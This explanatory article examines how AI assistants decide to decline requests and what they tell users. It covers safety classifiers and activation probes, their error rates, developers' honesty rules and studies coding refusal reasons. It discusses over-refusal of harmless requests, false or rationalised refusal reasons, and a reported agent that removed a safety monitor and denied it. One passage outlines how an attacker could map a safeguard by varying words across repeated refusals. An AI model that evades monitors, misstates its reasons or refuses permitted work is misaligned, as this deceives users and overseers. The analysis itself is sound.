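# How an AI assistant should explain declining a request when the cause is its own uncertainty

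## How an internal signal makes an assistant decline

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a neural network that produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. All three assistants sometimes decline, which means they leave all or part of a request undone. A refusal is declining because the request may be harmful or is against a rule, and an abstention is declining because the answer may be wrong or because nobody can know it.

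An assistant often declines because an internal risk signal, the system's numerical estimate of the chance of harm or error, has crossed a threshold. A score of 0.91 may be well founded, but it does not show which feature of the request raised it, and the user still needs an explanation. The trigger is what actually caused the system to decline, and the stated reason is what the assistant tells the user about the cause. An explanation is faithful if the stated reason matches the trigger, and rationalised if the stated reason is plausible but was made up afterwards and does not match.

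### From scores to a decision

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, set out a general scheme for turning scores into a decision. They use "abstention" for any refusal to answer a query, so their scheme covers refusals on grounds of harm as well as doubts about the answer. Call the request x and the draft answer y. Three functions, each with a value between 0 and 1, assess them:

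- a(x) is the degree to which anyone could answer the request.
- c(x, y) is the model's confidence in its answer.
- h is the fit with human values. The system computes it for the request alone, h(x), and for request and answer together, h(x, y).

Another function, r(x, y), determines whether the system abstains. The system abstains fully when r is 1, returns the answer when r is 0, and abstains partially when r is in between. If any score is 0, r is 1, and if all scores are 1, r is 0. Otherwise, a function M combines the scores to give r. The designer chooses M, which can be a weighted average, a logical rule or a threshold.

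The choice of M affects what can be explained after the assistant declines. If M is based on a plain average, a request that scores 0.9 for answerability, 0.9 for confidence and 0.3 for values gets 0.7, and so does a request with the confidence and values scores swapped. The first request carries a risk of harm and the second a risk of error, but a component that receives only the average has no way to distinguish them.

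Wen and colleagues also list five ways to word an abstention. The model may say that it cannot assist, dispute the question, give several views without choosing one, answer cautiously with a disclaimer, or admit that it lacks the knowledge. Their formula covers only the decision to abstain, not which wording to use for which low score.

### Where the signal arises

In current assistants, the signal can come from a classifier, a probe, a learned disposition or a confidence estimate. These differ in how much of the signal reaches the person or system that writes the message.

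A classifier is a separate model that scores a request or an answer for risk. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules, which permit help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but forbid help with making certain controlled chemicals. The version in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, scores each answer together with the request that prompted it. Other classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reason directly from a written policy. OpenAI says in its technical report that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better, so the more accurate classifier may be one that gives no reasons for its score.

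The model that writes the assistant's replies has no access to an outside classifier's score. Such classifiers block harmful output but "don't directly influence the model's behavior", according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers who build on models such as Claude Fable 5, a refusal that comes before any output has no text. The system attaches a policy category, such as "cyber", and a one-line explanation, but leaves both blank when the refusal fits no named category. For replies that a classifier cuts off midway, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* states that "No additional refusal message is included". The application's developer has to write the message the user reads, usually before the request arrives.

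A probe is a small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text, instead of the text itself. In the simplest design the score is

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is now the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The system intervenes when p exceeds a threshold. Because the assistant has already computed the activations, a probe costs very little to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one mid-sized open model, against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

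Developers have quickly moved probes into products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse while Claude generates a response. The system card, or safety document, that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 describes "activation classifiers" that can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

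A probe's score can be hard to trace to a particular word. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd token cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) present the Iris Cyber Probe, which they built to detect hacking. It updates a running memory at every token, so each score also reflects earlier messages. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is easier to trace because its score comes from the highest-scoring window of ten tokens, but finding that window does not explain why the text in it scored high.

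The assistant's model produces the activations that the probe scores, but it does not receive the score. Cunningham and colleagues list feeding classifier signals into the model's own text generation as future work. Anthropic describes activation patterns that reflect something like "this seems harmful" before the model has formed a response, and compares them to "gut intuitions". Experiments are needed to show whether a model can introspect on such a state, which means describing it in a report that causally depends on it.

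Developers also train the model itself to refuse, which puts the tendency in its weights rather than in a separate component. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of training Claude to refuse requests about producing biological or chemical weapons. The same model then declines the request and writes the message, so it has closer access to the cause of the refusal than in the other arrangements. This still gives little assurance that the message is accurate, because the model has no score in its text to read and may have learned a stock phrase along with the habit of refusing.

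The trigger can also lie outside the request. OpenAI says in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that it can make the model refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people could then ask the same question and be treated differently, and an explanation that mentioned only the question would leave out part of the cause.

An assistant that declines because it is uncertain usually does so based on an estimate of its confidence. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and low probabilities for the tokens it chooses suggest doubt. Alternatively, a program can ask the model the same question ten times and count how many answers agree. Either estimate is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated model reports 70% confidence in each of a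 thousand answers, about 700 should be correct.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, applied the idea to declining in general. They trained a model to begin every reply with a marker meaning either "refuse" or "respond". The signal is the probability of the refusal marker, and the model declines when that probability passes a threshold, which the developer can change without retraining. In one of their examples, the question is when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model corrects the premise and names H.G. Wells as the author when the threshold is low, but replies that Orwell wrote the book in 1952 when it is high.

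This method gives the model some information about why it is declining, because the marker becomes part of the reply and stays in the model's context as it writes the rest of the message. In one version, Jain and colleagues used five refusal markers, with separate ones for unsafe and incomplete requests, so the model also receives a rough category, though they found that the categories overlap. The model never receives the probability, and with repeated sampling it receives no information about the cause unless the developer inserts the count into its instructions.

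A single product may combine several of these mechanisms. In an account of the preparations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes layers of trained refusals and system-level classifiers, and says it had already added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6. A user who reads "I can't help with that" can't tell which layer caused the refusal.

### Thresholds and base rates

Whatever its source, a signal makes mistakes, and how often a flag is mistaken depends on how rare harmful requests are. Take 10,000 requests, of which 1%, or 100, are harmful. Suppose the signal catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then flags 95 harmful requests and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, 293 in all. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged request is harmful is

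(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.32

The other 68% of flagged requests are false positives, meaning they are harmless. Most people whose requests the system declines did nothing wrong, even though the signal correctly leaves 98% of harmless requests unflagged. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same signal flags about 209 requests, and fewer than 5% of those are harmful.

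Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Say a setting that flags fewer requests catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The system then flags about 130 requests, 62% of them harmful, but it lets through 20 harmful requests, up from 5. A setting that is too sensitive causes over-refusal, which means the assistant refuses harmless requests.

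The invented figures are fairly close to real ones. Alfano and colleagues' probe detects 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected misses 8.58% of short attack requests and flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. It flags 6.71% of harmless questions about computer security, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

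That gap fits the developers' priorities. Kramár and colleagues use an error measure that gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. They consider it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally. False positives therefore fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, who also have the most use for an explanation.

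A second check can remove many of the mistakes. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a flag from the probe sends the exchange to a larger classifier instead of stopping the reply. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The team tested the system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live product. Of every 10,000 requests, the probe escalated about 550 and the full system flagged 5.

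Some of those five flags may have been right, because the paper's figure covers all production traffic, although Anthropic's summary describes them as refusals of harmless queries. But a low flag rate doesn't show that the flags are accurate. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, at least four of the five flags are mistaken.

### What the system is uncertain about

A nurse asks an assistant what dose of a common painkiller would kill an adult, and the signal fires. Its score could reflect any of several doubts.

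The assistant is unsure of the facts, because the lethal dose varies with body weight, tolerance and other medicines, and a wrong figure could itself do harm. It is also unsure why the nurse is asking. The person may want to check a prescription or assess an overdose, but may also be considering suicide, and may not be a nurse. The assistant is also unsure what the rules require. A policy may allow toxicity information for clinicians and forbid instructions for self-harm without covering cases where the assistant cannot verify a person's profession.

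Alfano and colleagues ran into two of these problems when preparing their training data. Some hacking techniques, such as scanning a network, are harmful only if the user has a malicious purpose, so the technique alone was not enough to decide the label. To apply the policy, they had a language model work through a fixed chart of policy questions and label a passage only if all the remaining possible outcomes agreed. They left passages unlabelled when the verdict was unclear under the policy, and did not train the probe on them directly. In use, the probe still scores such passages, and these scores look like any others.

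### Five messages to the nurse

If a probe score above the threshold triggered the refusal and the system has no further information, the assistant could send any of these messages.

| Message | Possible wording | What the nurse learns about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | Nothing |
| Citation of policy | "My guidelines don't allow me to give lethal doses." | That a rule forbids the answer, which nobody has checked |
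| False claim of inability | "I have no information about drug toxicity." | That the model lacks the knowledge, which is untrue |
| Accusation | "I won't help you hurt someone." | That the assistant has found a harmful purpose, which it has not |
| Plain statement | "An automated safety check flagged this question, so I haven't answered it. The check may be mistaken." | The trigger, and that it is fallible |

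At the error rates in the worked example, the accusation would be false for 198 of the 293 people who received it. A refusal that cites policy may be right that a rule against the answer exists and still misreport why the system declined. This can happen if the developer used the policy to label the probe's training data, because the score then loosely follows the policy. A bare refusal can't give a false reason, but the nurse may well infer one.

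Saying that an uncertainty flag caused the refusal is accurate only if the flag did cause it. A model that doesn't receive the flag's signal can't determine this, so another part of the system must either pass it that information or send the message itself.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for people whose messages were blocked, comes close to the plain statement. It says the filters "detected content that matched patterns" associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that they sometimes flag legitimate queries. Accidental triggers it lists include encoded data and the strings of letters and digits that programmers use to identify versions of their code. If one of those strings triggered the filters, a refusal that cited the rules on weapons would give the programmer the wrong reason.

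When the assistant declines, it could still help the nurse by combining an explanation with partial compliance, giving general, safe information, such as the signs of an overdose and how to reach a poison centre, but not the specific help requested. The system could also pass the flagged request to a fallback model, which is usually weaker. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 system card that its safeguards can create friction for benign users, and it lets people retry their prompts on less capable models.

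## What honesty requires: the arguments and the developers' published rules

An explanation for declining can make up to four claims, and each can be true, false or missing:

- that the assistant withheld help
- which part of the request it left undone
- what caused it to decline
- how sure the system is that the request was harmful or the answer wrong

Whether an omission is honest depends on what the user will assume as a result. A nurse who reads "I can't help with that" knows that the refusal had a cause and that the assistant has not given it. But if the assistant replies with three paragraphs on the signs of an overdose and never mentions that it left out the dose, the nurse will reasonably take this for the best answer it has and won't know that it withheld anything.

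Giving the nurse a false reason for declining is worse than giving none, because the nurse will act on it. A nurse who believes the assistant knows nothing about toxicity won't ask related questions that it could answer. If the nurse believes a rule forbids the answer, they won't reword the question or report a mistake, although either might work if the flag was a false positive.

Honesty requires a model to have grounds for the cause it states, as well as to avoid known falsehoods. Giving a false cause is lying only if the speaker believes it is false. A doctor who announces a diagnosis without examining the patient may be sincere, but still claims knowledge that only an examination could provide. A model that has not received the probe's score does something similar when it tells the nurse that its guidelines forbid the answer.

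Citing policy is the hardest of the five messages to judge, because a rule against stating lethal doses may have shaped the probe's training data. One test is whether the assistant would have answered if the probe had not fired. If so, the rule doesn't explain why this nurse got no answer, since it was in place either way. The nurse would need to be told that the probe fired, possibly by mistake. If the model would have refused anyway because it was trained on the rule, citing the policy is true but incomplete.

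The table applies the four claims to the five messages, assuming that a probe score caused the refusal.

| Message | Help withheld | Part left undone | Cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | True | Vague | Missing | Missing |
| Citation of policy | True | True | False if the assistant would have answered without the flag | Overstated |
| False claim of inability | Denied | False | False | Overstated |
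| Accusation | True | Vague | False | Overstated |
| Plain statement | True | True | True | True but weak |

The bare refusal is honest because it contains no falsehood, but it gives the nurse little to act on. The plain statement makes all four claims truthfully, but "the check may be mistaken" suggests an occasional error. In the worked example, most flags were false positives, so a calibrated message would say that most such flags are wrong. To write that, the developer needs an estimate of how rare harmful requests are, which the probe does not supply.

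### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model. The company treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave and uses it at several stages of training. Claude uses the text to write practice conversations and rank possible replies, and Anthropic can then use the results to train later models.

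The constitution allows Claude to decline without giving its reasons, but Claude must be open that it is not helping and must not give a deliberately worse answer while appearing to do its best. A business that builds a product on Claude can narrow what the model helps with, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

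The nurse's question shows why the ban on secretly giving worse answers matters. Suppose Claude gave a deliberately inaccurate figure instead of the real lethal dose. If the figure were too high, a nurse checking a prescription might approve a dangerous dose because it looked safe, whereas a refusal would have led the nurse to check a reference book.

Allowing Claude to decline without saying why also suits a model that has trouble identifying its own reasons for declining. If Claude had to give a reason every time it declined, it would have to invent one whenever it did not know. But Claude still may not choose to invent a reason, because Anthropic also holds it to high standards of honesty.

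These rules cover what Claude writes, but not the messages that developers write for requests blocked by an outside classifier. A developer could show the nurse the message "I have no information about drug toxicity" without Claude breaking any rule.

### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant not to mislead people. Saying something it knows to be false is a lie of commission. Keeping quiet on purpose about a fact that would significantly alter what the user believes is a lie of omission.

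This standard may be stricter than Anthropic's about withholding the reason for a refusal. The nurse would see the refusal differently if told it came from a check that is wrong two times in three, so deliberately hiding this could count as a lie of omission. Yet OpenAI also approved refusals without explanation for users who openly state an illicit purpose. The two positions are compatible if the test is what the user still needs to know. The nurse, unlike someone who asks how much explosive to buy for a bomb, cannot work out why the assistant refused.

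For most other refusals, the 2025 Spec told the assistant to explain briefly why it could not answer in full and then give whatever safe help it could. This advice was a "guideline", the lowest level of authority in the document, so even an implicit cue from a developer or user could override it. The rule against lying ranked one level higher, so only an explicit instruction could override it. In one example, a developer tells the model to hide that it is based on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred".

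OpenAI demanded more when the law was the cause. If local law required the assistant to leave something out, every affected response had to say what type of information was missing and why, without revealing the content. OpenAI placed this duty at the "system" level, where developers and users could not remove it. A nurse whose question had set off a safety check had no comparable guarantee.

#### When the Spec allowed feigned ignorance

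The 2025 Spec made one exception that bears on false claims of inability. If a straight answer would expose hazardous or confidential information, the assistant should answer as if it did not have that information. In the Spec's example, a user lists steps for mixing chemicals X, Y and Z and asks whether the model knows of any application, hoping to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon. The approved reply begins "I'm not aware of any such applications". OpenAI labels this a lie of omission, but if the model recognises the recipe, the sentence is a false statement rather than an omission.

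The argument for the exception is that a refusal can give away a secret. An attacker can guess a confidential text one word at a time and treat each refusal as a sign that the guess was right. If each word could be any of 10,000, a ten-word text has 10⁴⁰ possible versions, but an attacker who can confirm each word separately needs at most 100,000 guesses. Refusing right and wrong guesses alike also protects the secret, and the Spec includes an example of that too.

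None of this justifies telling the nurse that the assistant has no information on toxicity. The nurse is asking for a figure, not testing a guess, so a refusal reveals nothing about the figure. OpenAI expected the exception to matter very rarely in normal use, and ranked the possible outcomes accordingly, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and the exposure of confidential information. The assistant can refuse the nurse safely, so it has no reason to choose an outcome ranked below refusal.

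#### The ban on asking about intent

Under the 2025 Spec, an assistant that doubted the nurse's purpose could not ask about it if the answer would decide whether to refuse. For example, if a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and shows no sign of wanting to build it, the assistant should calculate the volume. Asking "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" counts as a violation. OpenAI did allow questions about purpose that help the assistant give useful help. An assistant that won't give out a mayor's private phone number may ask why the user wants to get in touch, so that it can suggest an official channel.

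The Spec gives no reason for the ban, but one possible reason is that asking would put harmless users under suspicion and give the assistant almost no information. In the worked example, the signal flagged requests from 293 people, of whom 95 (32%) had a harmful purpose and 198 did not. Suppose the assistant asked all of them why they wanted the information, and one in ten of the harmful users admitted the truth. About 283 people would give an innocent answer, and about 85 of them (30%) would still have a harmful purpose.

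There is a drawback, because the 2025 Spec also lists uncertainty about how a user might act on information among the kinds the assistant can express. The assistant could therefore tell the nurse that it can't judge how someone will use information about a lethal dose, but it could not invite the nurse to resolve that uncertainty. It could still offer help that is safe whatever the purpose.

#### Citing a policy and inventing a justification

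In one example in the 2025 Spec, a user asks whether it is all right to enjoy reading erotica with a spouse, then asks why the assistant won't help write some. In the approved reply, the assistant names OpenAI's policy as the cause, mentions that the company is considering a change, and offers to critique the user's own stories. OpenAI marks a bare "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation because it "refuses to engage". It gives the same mark to a reply in which the assistant argues that there are strong reasons for restricting such content and that a clear boundary prevents misuse.

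The Spec does not explain what is wrong with the second reply. The most likely problem is that the assistant presents its own arguments as the reason for the refusal, when the actual reason is OpenAI's policy. Even if the arguments are good, they are a rationalised explanation if the assistant would have refused without them.

Citing policy is acceptable here because the policy caused the refusal, but it is not always acceptable. When a probe score stopped an answer the model would otherwise have given, the equivalent of the approved reply is to name the automated check. The example also suggests that silence becomes harder to defend once the user has asked why, a distinction missing from both developers' general rules.

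Two style rules in the 2025 Spec affect the wording of a refusal. The first told the assistant not to judge or preach, and one of its examples resembles the accusation in the nurse's case. A user wants help with content that makes a competitor look bad, and the assistant declines to help "with spreading negative or false information". The Spec called this a violation because the assistant had no basis for assuming that the user planned to write anything false. The second rule, aimed at padding, forbade "meta commentary on the assistant" in refusals. OpenAI's examples are stock phrases such as "I regret to inform you", but a literal reading could also rule out "an automated safety check flagged this question", which is the one accurate statement of the cause.

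#### Declining because the answer may be wrong

When the assistant abstains, it can often give a reason the user can do something about. In another of the 2025 examples, a user uploads a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the medicine is for. The assistant should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. Replying "I can't answer that" and guessing that the medicine is ibuprofen are both violations.

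OpenAI ranked the outcomes of a factual question from a confident right answer down through a hedged right answer, no answer and a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong answer. The ranking gives only the order, so it does not settle how sure an assistant must be before it answers. Say that a hedged right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a hedged wrong answer costs L. If the chance of being right is p, the assistant should answer when

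p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 50% sure. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm, which is plausible for the dose of a dangerous drug, the threshold rises to 95%. An assistant that is 80% sure of its figure should then decline to give it, but saying "I don't know" would be misleading. The 2025 Spec reserves that phrase for cases where the assistant has no leading guess. The assistant could accurately say that it has a figure in mind but isn't sure enough of it, given the danger of a mistake.

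### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. The new version governs its current models, and an older example applies only where the new text keeps it. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address, so it reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

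According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". That covers three of the four claims well: withholding help and leaving out a part are things the model does, and its confidence falls under what it is uncertain about. The fourth claim, the cause, is covered only if the model knows it, and a model that never receives the probe's score doesn't know the cause.

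The update also drops most of the detailed style guidance. The 2025 advice to briefly explain a refusal was in the style chapter, with advice on tone and formatting, which was an odd place for it because an explanation affects whether users understand what happened to them. Under the new structure, the better argument for explaining a refusal rests on honesty and on human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For example, knowing that a fallible check caused the refusal gives a nurse more choices.

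Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the "red line" principles unaltered. The red lines section of the 2025 text includes a commitment that people using products such as ChatGPT should have transparency into the important rules and reasons behind the models' behaviour. OpenAI said it would provide this mainly through the Spec itself. The commitment therefore gives users access to the general rules, but does not extend to explaining why a model refused a particular request.

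Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which do not teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The nurse's question is difficult because minimising harm, being transparent and supporting the nurse's agency favour different replies. Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance on context as having the model draw on a user's history silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible when the history affects the tone of an answer, but if something in the history contributed to a refusal, leaving it unmentioned hides part of the cause.

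Both developers admit that their models fall short of the published rules. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and that a week earlier the company had described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. On its alignment blog, OpenAI scored the later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Spec. That score covers every kind of behaviour in the document, so the figure for explanations of refusals could be much higher or lower.

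### Should the assistant give detailed reasons?

Neither developer's rules specify how much detail an honest explanation should contain. "An automated check flagged this" and "the check flagged this because you mentioned a drug, a quantity and death" could both be true of the same refusal.

Supporters of detail can argue that it lets users contest the decision, rephrase the request or go elsewhere, but these require different amounts of information. To go elsewhere, the nurse needs to know only that the assistant has withheld the dose, which Anthropic's rule already guarantees. To contest the refusal, the nurse needs to know that an automated check made it and that such checks make mistakes. Only rephrasing requires knowing which feature raised the score. The programmer whose version identifiers set off a weapons filter could delete them and carry on if the assistant identified them as the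 cause.

Contesting a refusal also requires a person or system to review the complaint. Without one, explaining how the check works gives the nurse grounds to complain but no way to get the refusal reversed. But this is a reason to provide a review, and even without one the nurse benefits from knowing that the refusal was not a judgment of wrongdoing.

The usual objection to giving a detailed reason is that it helps people probe the safeguards. The assistant can't tell the programmer from an attacker, so a hint that helps one to rephrase helps both. Suppose a detailed reason lets one in ten of the 198 harmless requests that the signal flagged, and one in ten of the 95 harmful ones, succeed on a second attempt. About 20 harmless requests and between 9 and 10 harmful ones then get through. The detail is worth giving only if one harmful success does less than about twice as much harm as one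 harmless success does good. A harmful success plainly does far more harm than that when the request is about nerve agents, but may not when it is for a rude limerick. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the signal flags about 21 harmless requests for each harmful one, and the case for detail is stronger.

Withholding the reason gives a safeguard only limited protection, because an attacker can learn a lot from the refusals alone. Suppose a request contains 20 words that might have raised the safeguard's score. The attacker replaces all of them, and the request goes through. The attacker then restores the words one at a time, keeping each one that causes no refusal. After 21 attempts, the attacker has a version that gets past the check with few unnecessary changes. A message naming the words would have saved most of those attempts, and a message giving the exact score would have shown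 the effect of every edit. Saying only that a check caused the refusal would save far fewer attempts, though it would tell the attacker which layer of the system to work on, which helps when a product combines several.

Repeated attempts also put the attacker at risk of detection if the developer watches for them. Twenty-one similar requests in a row look suspicious, but one request followed by a corrected version looks like it came from an ordinary user. This is the best argument for keeping the triggering feature private in the most dangerous fields, even though the secrecy is imperfect.

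A detailed explanation can also make an innocent user feel accused. A gardener who asks about pesticides and reads that the question "matched patterns associated with chemical weapons" may be alarmed or insulted, even though the statement is about the text and not the gardener. Wording such as "This check often flags ordinary questions about pesticides" reduces the problem because it names the same subject without suggesting a motive. A vaguer message doesn't reliably spare people's feelings either, since a user who gets no reason may imagine a worse one. Experiments are needed to find out which wording people resent.

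The most serious difficulty here is that the details may be wrong. A model asked for specifics can't take them from the score, and a fluent model will usually generate plausible ones from elsewhere. Each added detail makes the explanation more convincing to the nurse, but also more likely to contain an error. If an explanation contains five independent details and each has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

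One option is to limit the explanation to facts that the system has recorded: which component fired, which policy category it belongs to and how often its flags prove mistaken. The assistant can then explain the refusal without guessing or accusing the user. This will disappoint a user who wants to know which word triggered the refusal, but the user can cite the explanation in a complaint, the developer can check it against a log, and an attacker learns little from it. A more specific explanation needs evidence that the feature it names raised the score.

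### Legal duties to give reasons

American lenders have long had to explain decisions based on scores. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender cannot just cite internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. By that standard, both citing policy and the plain statement to the nurse would be inadequate. The official commentary suggests that a lender could find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who passed or only just passed, then report the largest shortfalls. This works for a scorecard that adds up points for named factors such as length of employment, but a probe adds up thousands of activations, most of which have no name that an applicant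 or a nurse would recognise.

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to hosting services generally since February 2024, requires something closer to the plain statement. When a service removes or restricts a user's content, or suspends their account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts the service relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to seek redress. The article concerns material that users supply for the service to store or publish, so it fits poorly with an assistant that declines to answer a question.

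## Studies of what assistants say when they decline

Developers' rules describe what an assistant should say when it declines. To find out what assistants actually say, researchers collect replies and code them, sorting them into categories using a written guide. Coding shows how often assistants give each reason, but not whether that reason caused the refusal. For example, "This could hurt someone" reads the same whether the risk of harm caused the refusal or the model added the sentence afterwards.

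### Coding the main reason

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 12 models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. They ran four of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted each version separately, which makes 16 models and 3,200 replies. About two-thirds of the requests came from a test set for refusals and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. The scheme for coding the replies has three layers:

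- Action is whether the reply does all, part or none of what the user asked.
- Rationale is the main reason the reply gives for declining. It can be an inability, a policy or ethics, which includes harm and illegality. A reply with no reason counts as bare.
- Form is how the reply words the refusal. Coders note whether it is direct or implied and look for 11 features, such as an apology, a hedge, a condemnation of the request or an offer of other help.

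Li and colleagues code a reply's rationale and form only if the reply does none of the task. They apply this strictly, so a reply that told the nurse the signs of an overdose but not the lethal dose would count as doing none of it. Models gave substitute help of this kind in 39% of their refusals.

To find the main reason, a coder first locates the refusal phrase, such as "I can't help with that". Stock phrases like "As an AI" don't count as reasons. If the reply gives several reasons, the coder picks the one closest to the refusal phrase, or the first one if there is no such phrase. In the reply "I can't help with that because someone could get hurt, and my guidelines forbid it", the coder records ethics as the main reason and doesn't count the guidelines. Assistants may therefore mention policies more often than the figures suggest.

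Two of the researchers independently coded a sample and agreed on the main reason for all 77 refusals in it. GPT-5.5 matched their answer in 72 of the 77, an error rate of about 6%, and then coded the full set. The sizes of the smallest categories are therefore only rough estimates.

### How often the assistant gives a reason

The models refused in 2,461 replies. These are the counts for all 16 models and for five of them.

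| Model | Refusals | Bare | Inability | Policy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 2,461 | 567 (23%) | 19 (0.8%) | 148 (6%) | 1,727 (70%) |
| GPT-4o | 157 | 145 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 140 | 0 | 5 | 38 |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 110 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 82 |

Assistants gave some reason in 77% of refusals. GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, which are among the oldest models, produced more than two-thirds of the refusals without one. Excluding those three models, the share with a reason rises to 91%. Letting a model think before it answers doesn't reliably make it explain more. When models did so, refusals without a reason fell from 18% to 9% in one Qwen model but rose from 9% to 15% in GPT-5.3.

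These counts leave out 58 requests for which the developer's system blocked the reply and the user received no text from the model and no explanation. These are the clearest cases of a separate safety filter causing the refusal. Most of the counted refusals probably came from behavior the models learned in training, so the 77% figure is weak evidence of what users read when a classifier or probe intervenes.

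The scheme also has no category for explaining that an automated check flagged the request. A coder would probably file this explanation under policy, which covers every constraint the system imposes. So at most 6% of the refusals gave it as their main reason, and the real figure may be zero.

### Earlier taxonomies: "cannot" and "should not"

Earlier researchers mostly classified the situations in which a model should decline, and paid less attention to the wording. In 2024, Faeze Brahman and colleagues argued that safety was too narrow a basis. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), a post by the research institute behind the work, lists four other kinds of request that call for something besides a direct answer:

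- incomplete requests, which rest on a false assumption or lack a necessary detail
- unsupported requests, such as questions about events after the model's training data ends
- indeterminate requests, which have no single right answer
- humanising requests, which treat the model as a person

The right response depends on the kind of request, and ranges from a flat refusal to correcting the assumption or admitting an inability. Models of the time often did none of these, and directly answered up to 30% of incomplete and unsupported requests. When asked to draw a diagram of the nervous system, GPT-4 wrote a description without saying that it couldn't draw, which is the opposite of falsely claiming an inability.

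von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, divided refusals into those where the model lacks the means to do the task and those where it ought not to. Under these two headings they set out 16 categories, including missing information and missing skills on one side and privacy and legal compliance on the other. Human coders labelled 8,650 refusals from public datasets of the kind developers use to train assistants.

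When four coders labelled the same 501 refusals, all four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases. They disagreed partly because many refusals gave no reason, so they had to infer one from the request. If a user asks how to create a dangerous virus and the model replies "Sorry, I can't help with that", coders following the guide label the refusal as hazardous information. Li and colleagues would call the same reply bare. The older label is a guess about what triggered the refusal, based on what would make sense to a person, so a count of such labels can't show how often the assistant explained itself.

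The "cannot" and "should not" headings remain useful because users act differently on the two claims. If the assistant gives one as the reason when the other is the cause, users act on the wrong claim.

### Rules presented as inability

In Li and colleagues' data, a claimed inability was the main reason given in 19 refusals, or 0.8%. Some of these claims may have been true. The count excludes the ordinary "I can't help with that", which coders treat as a refusal rather than a statement about ability, although a user could take "can't" literally.

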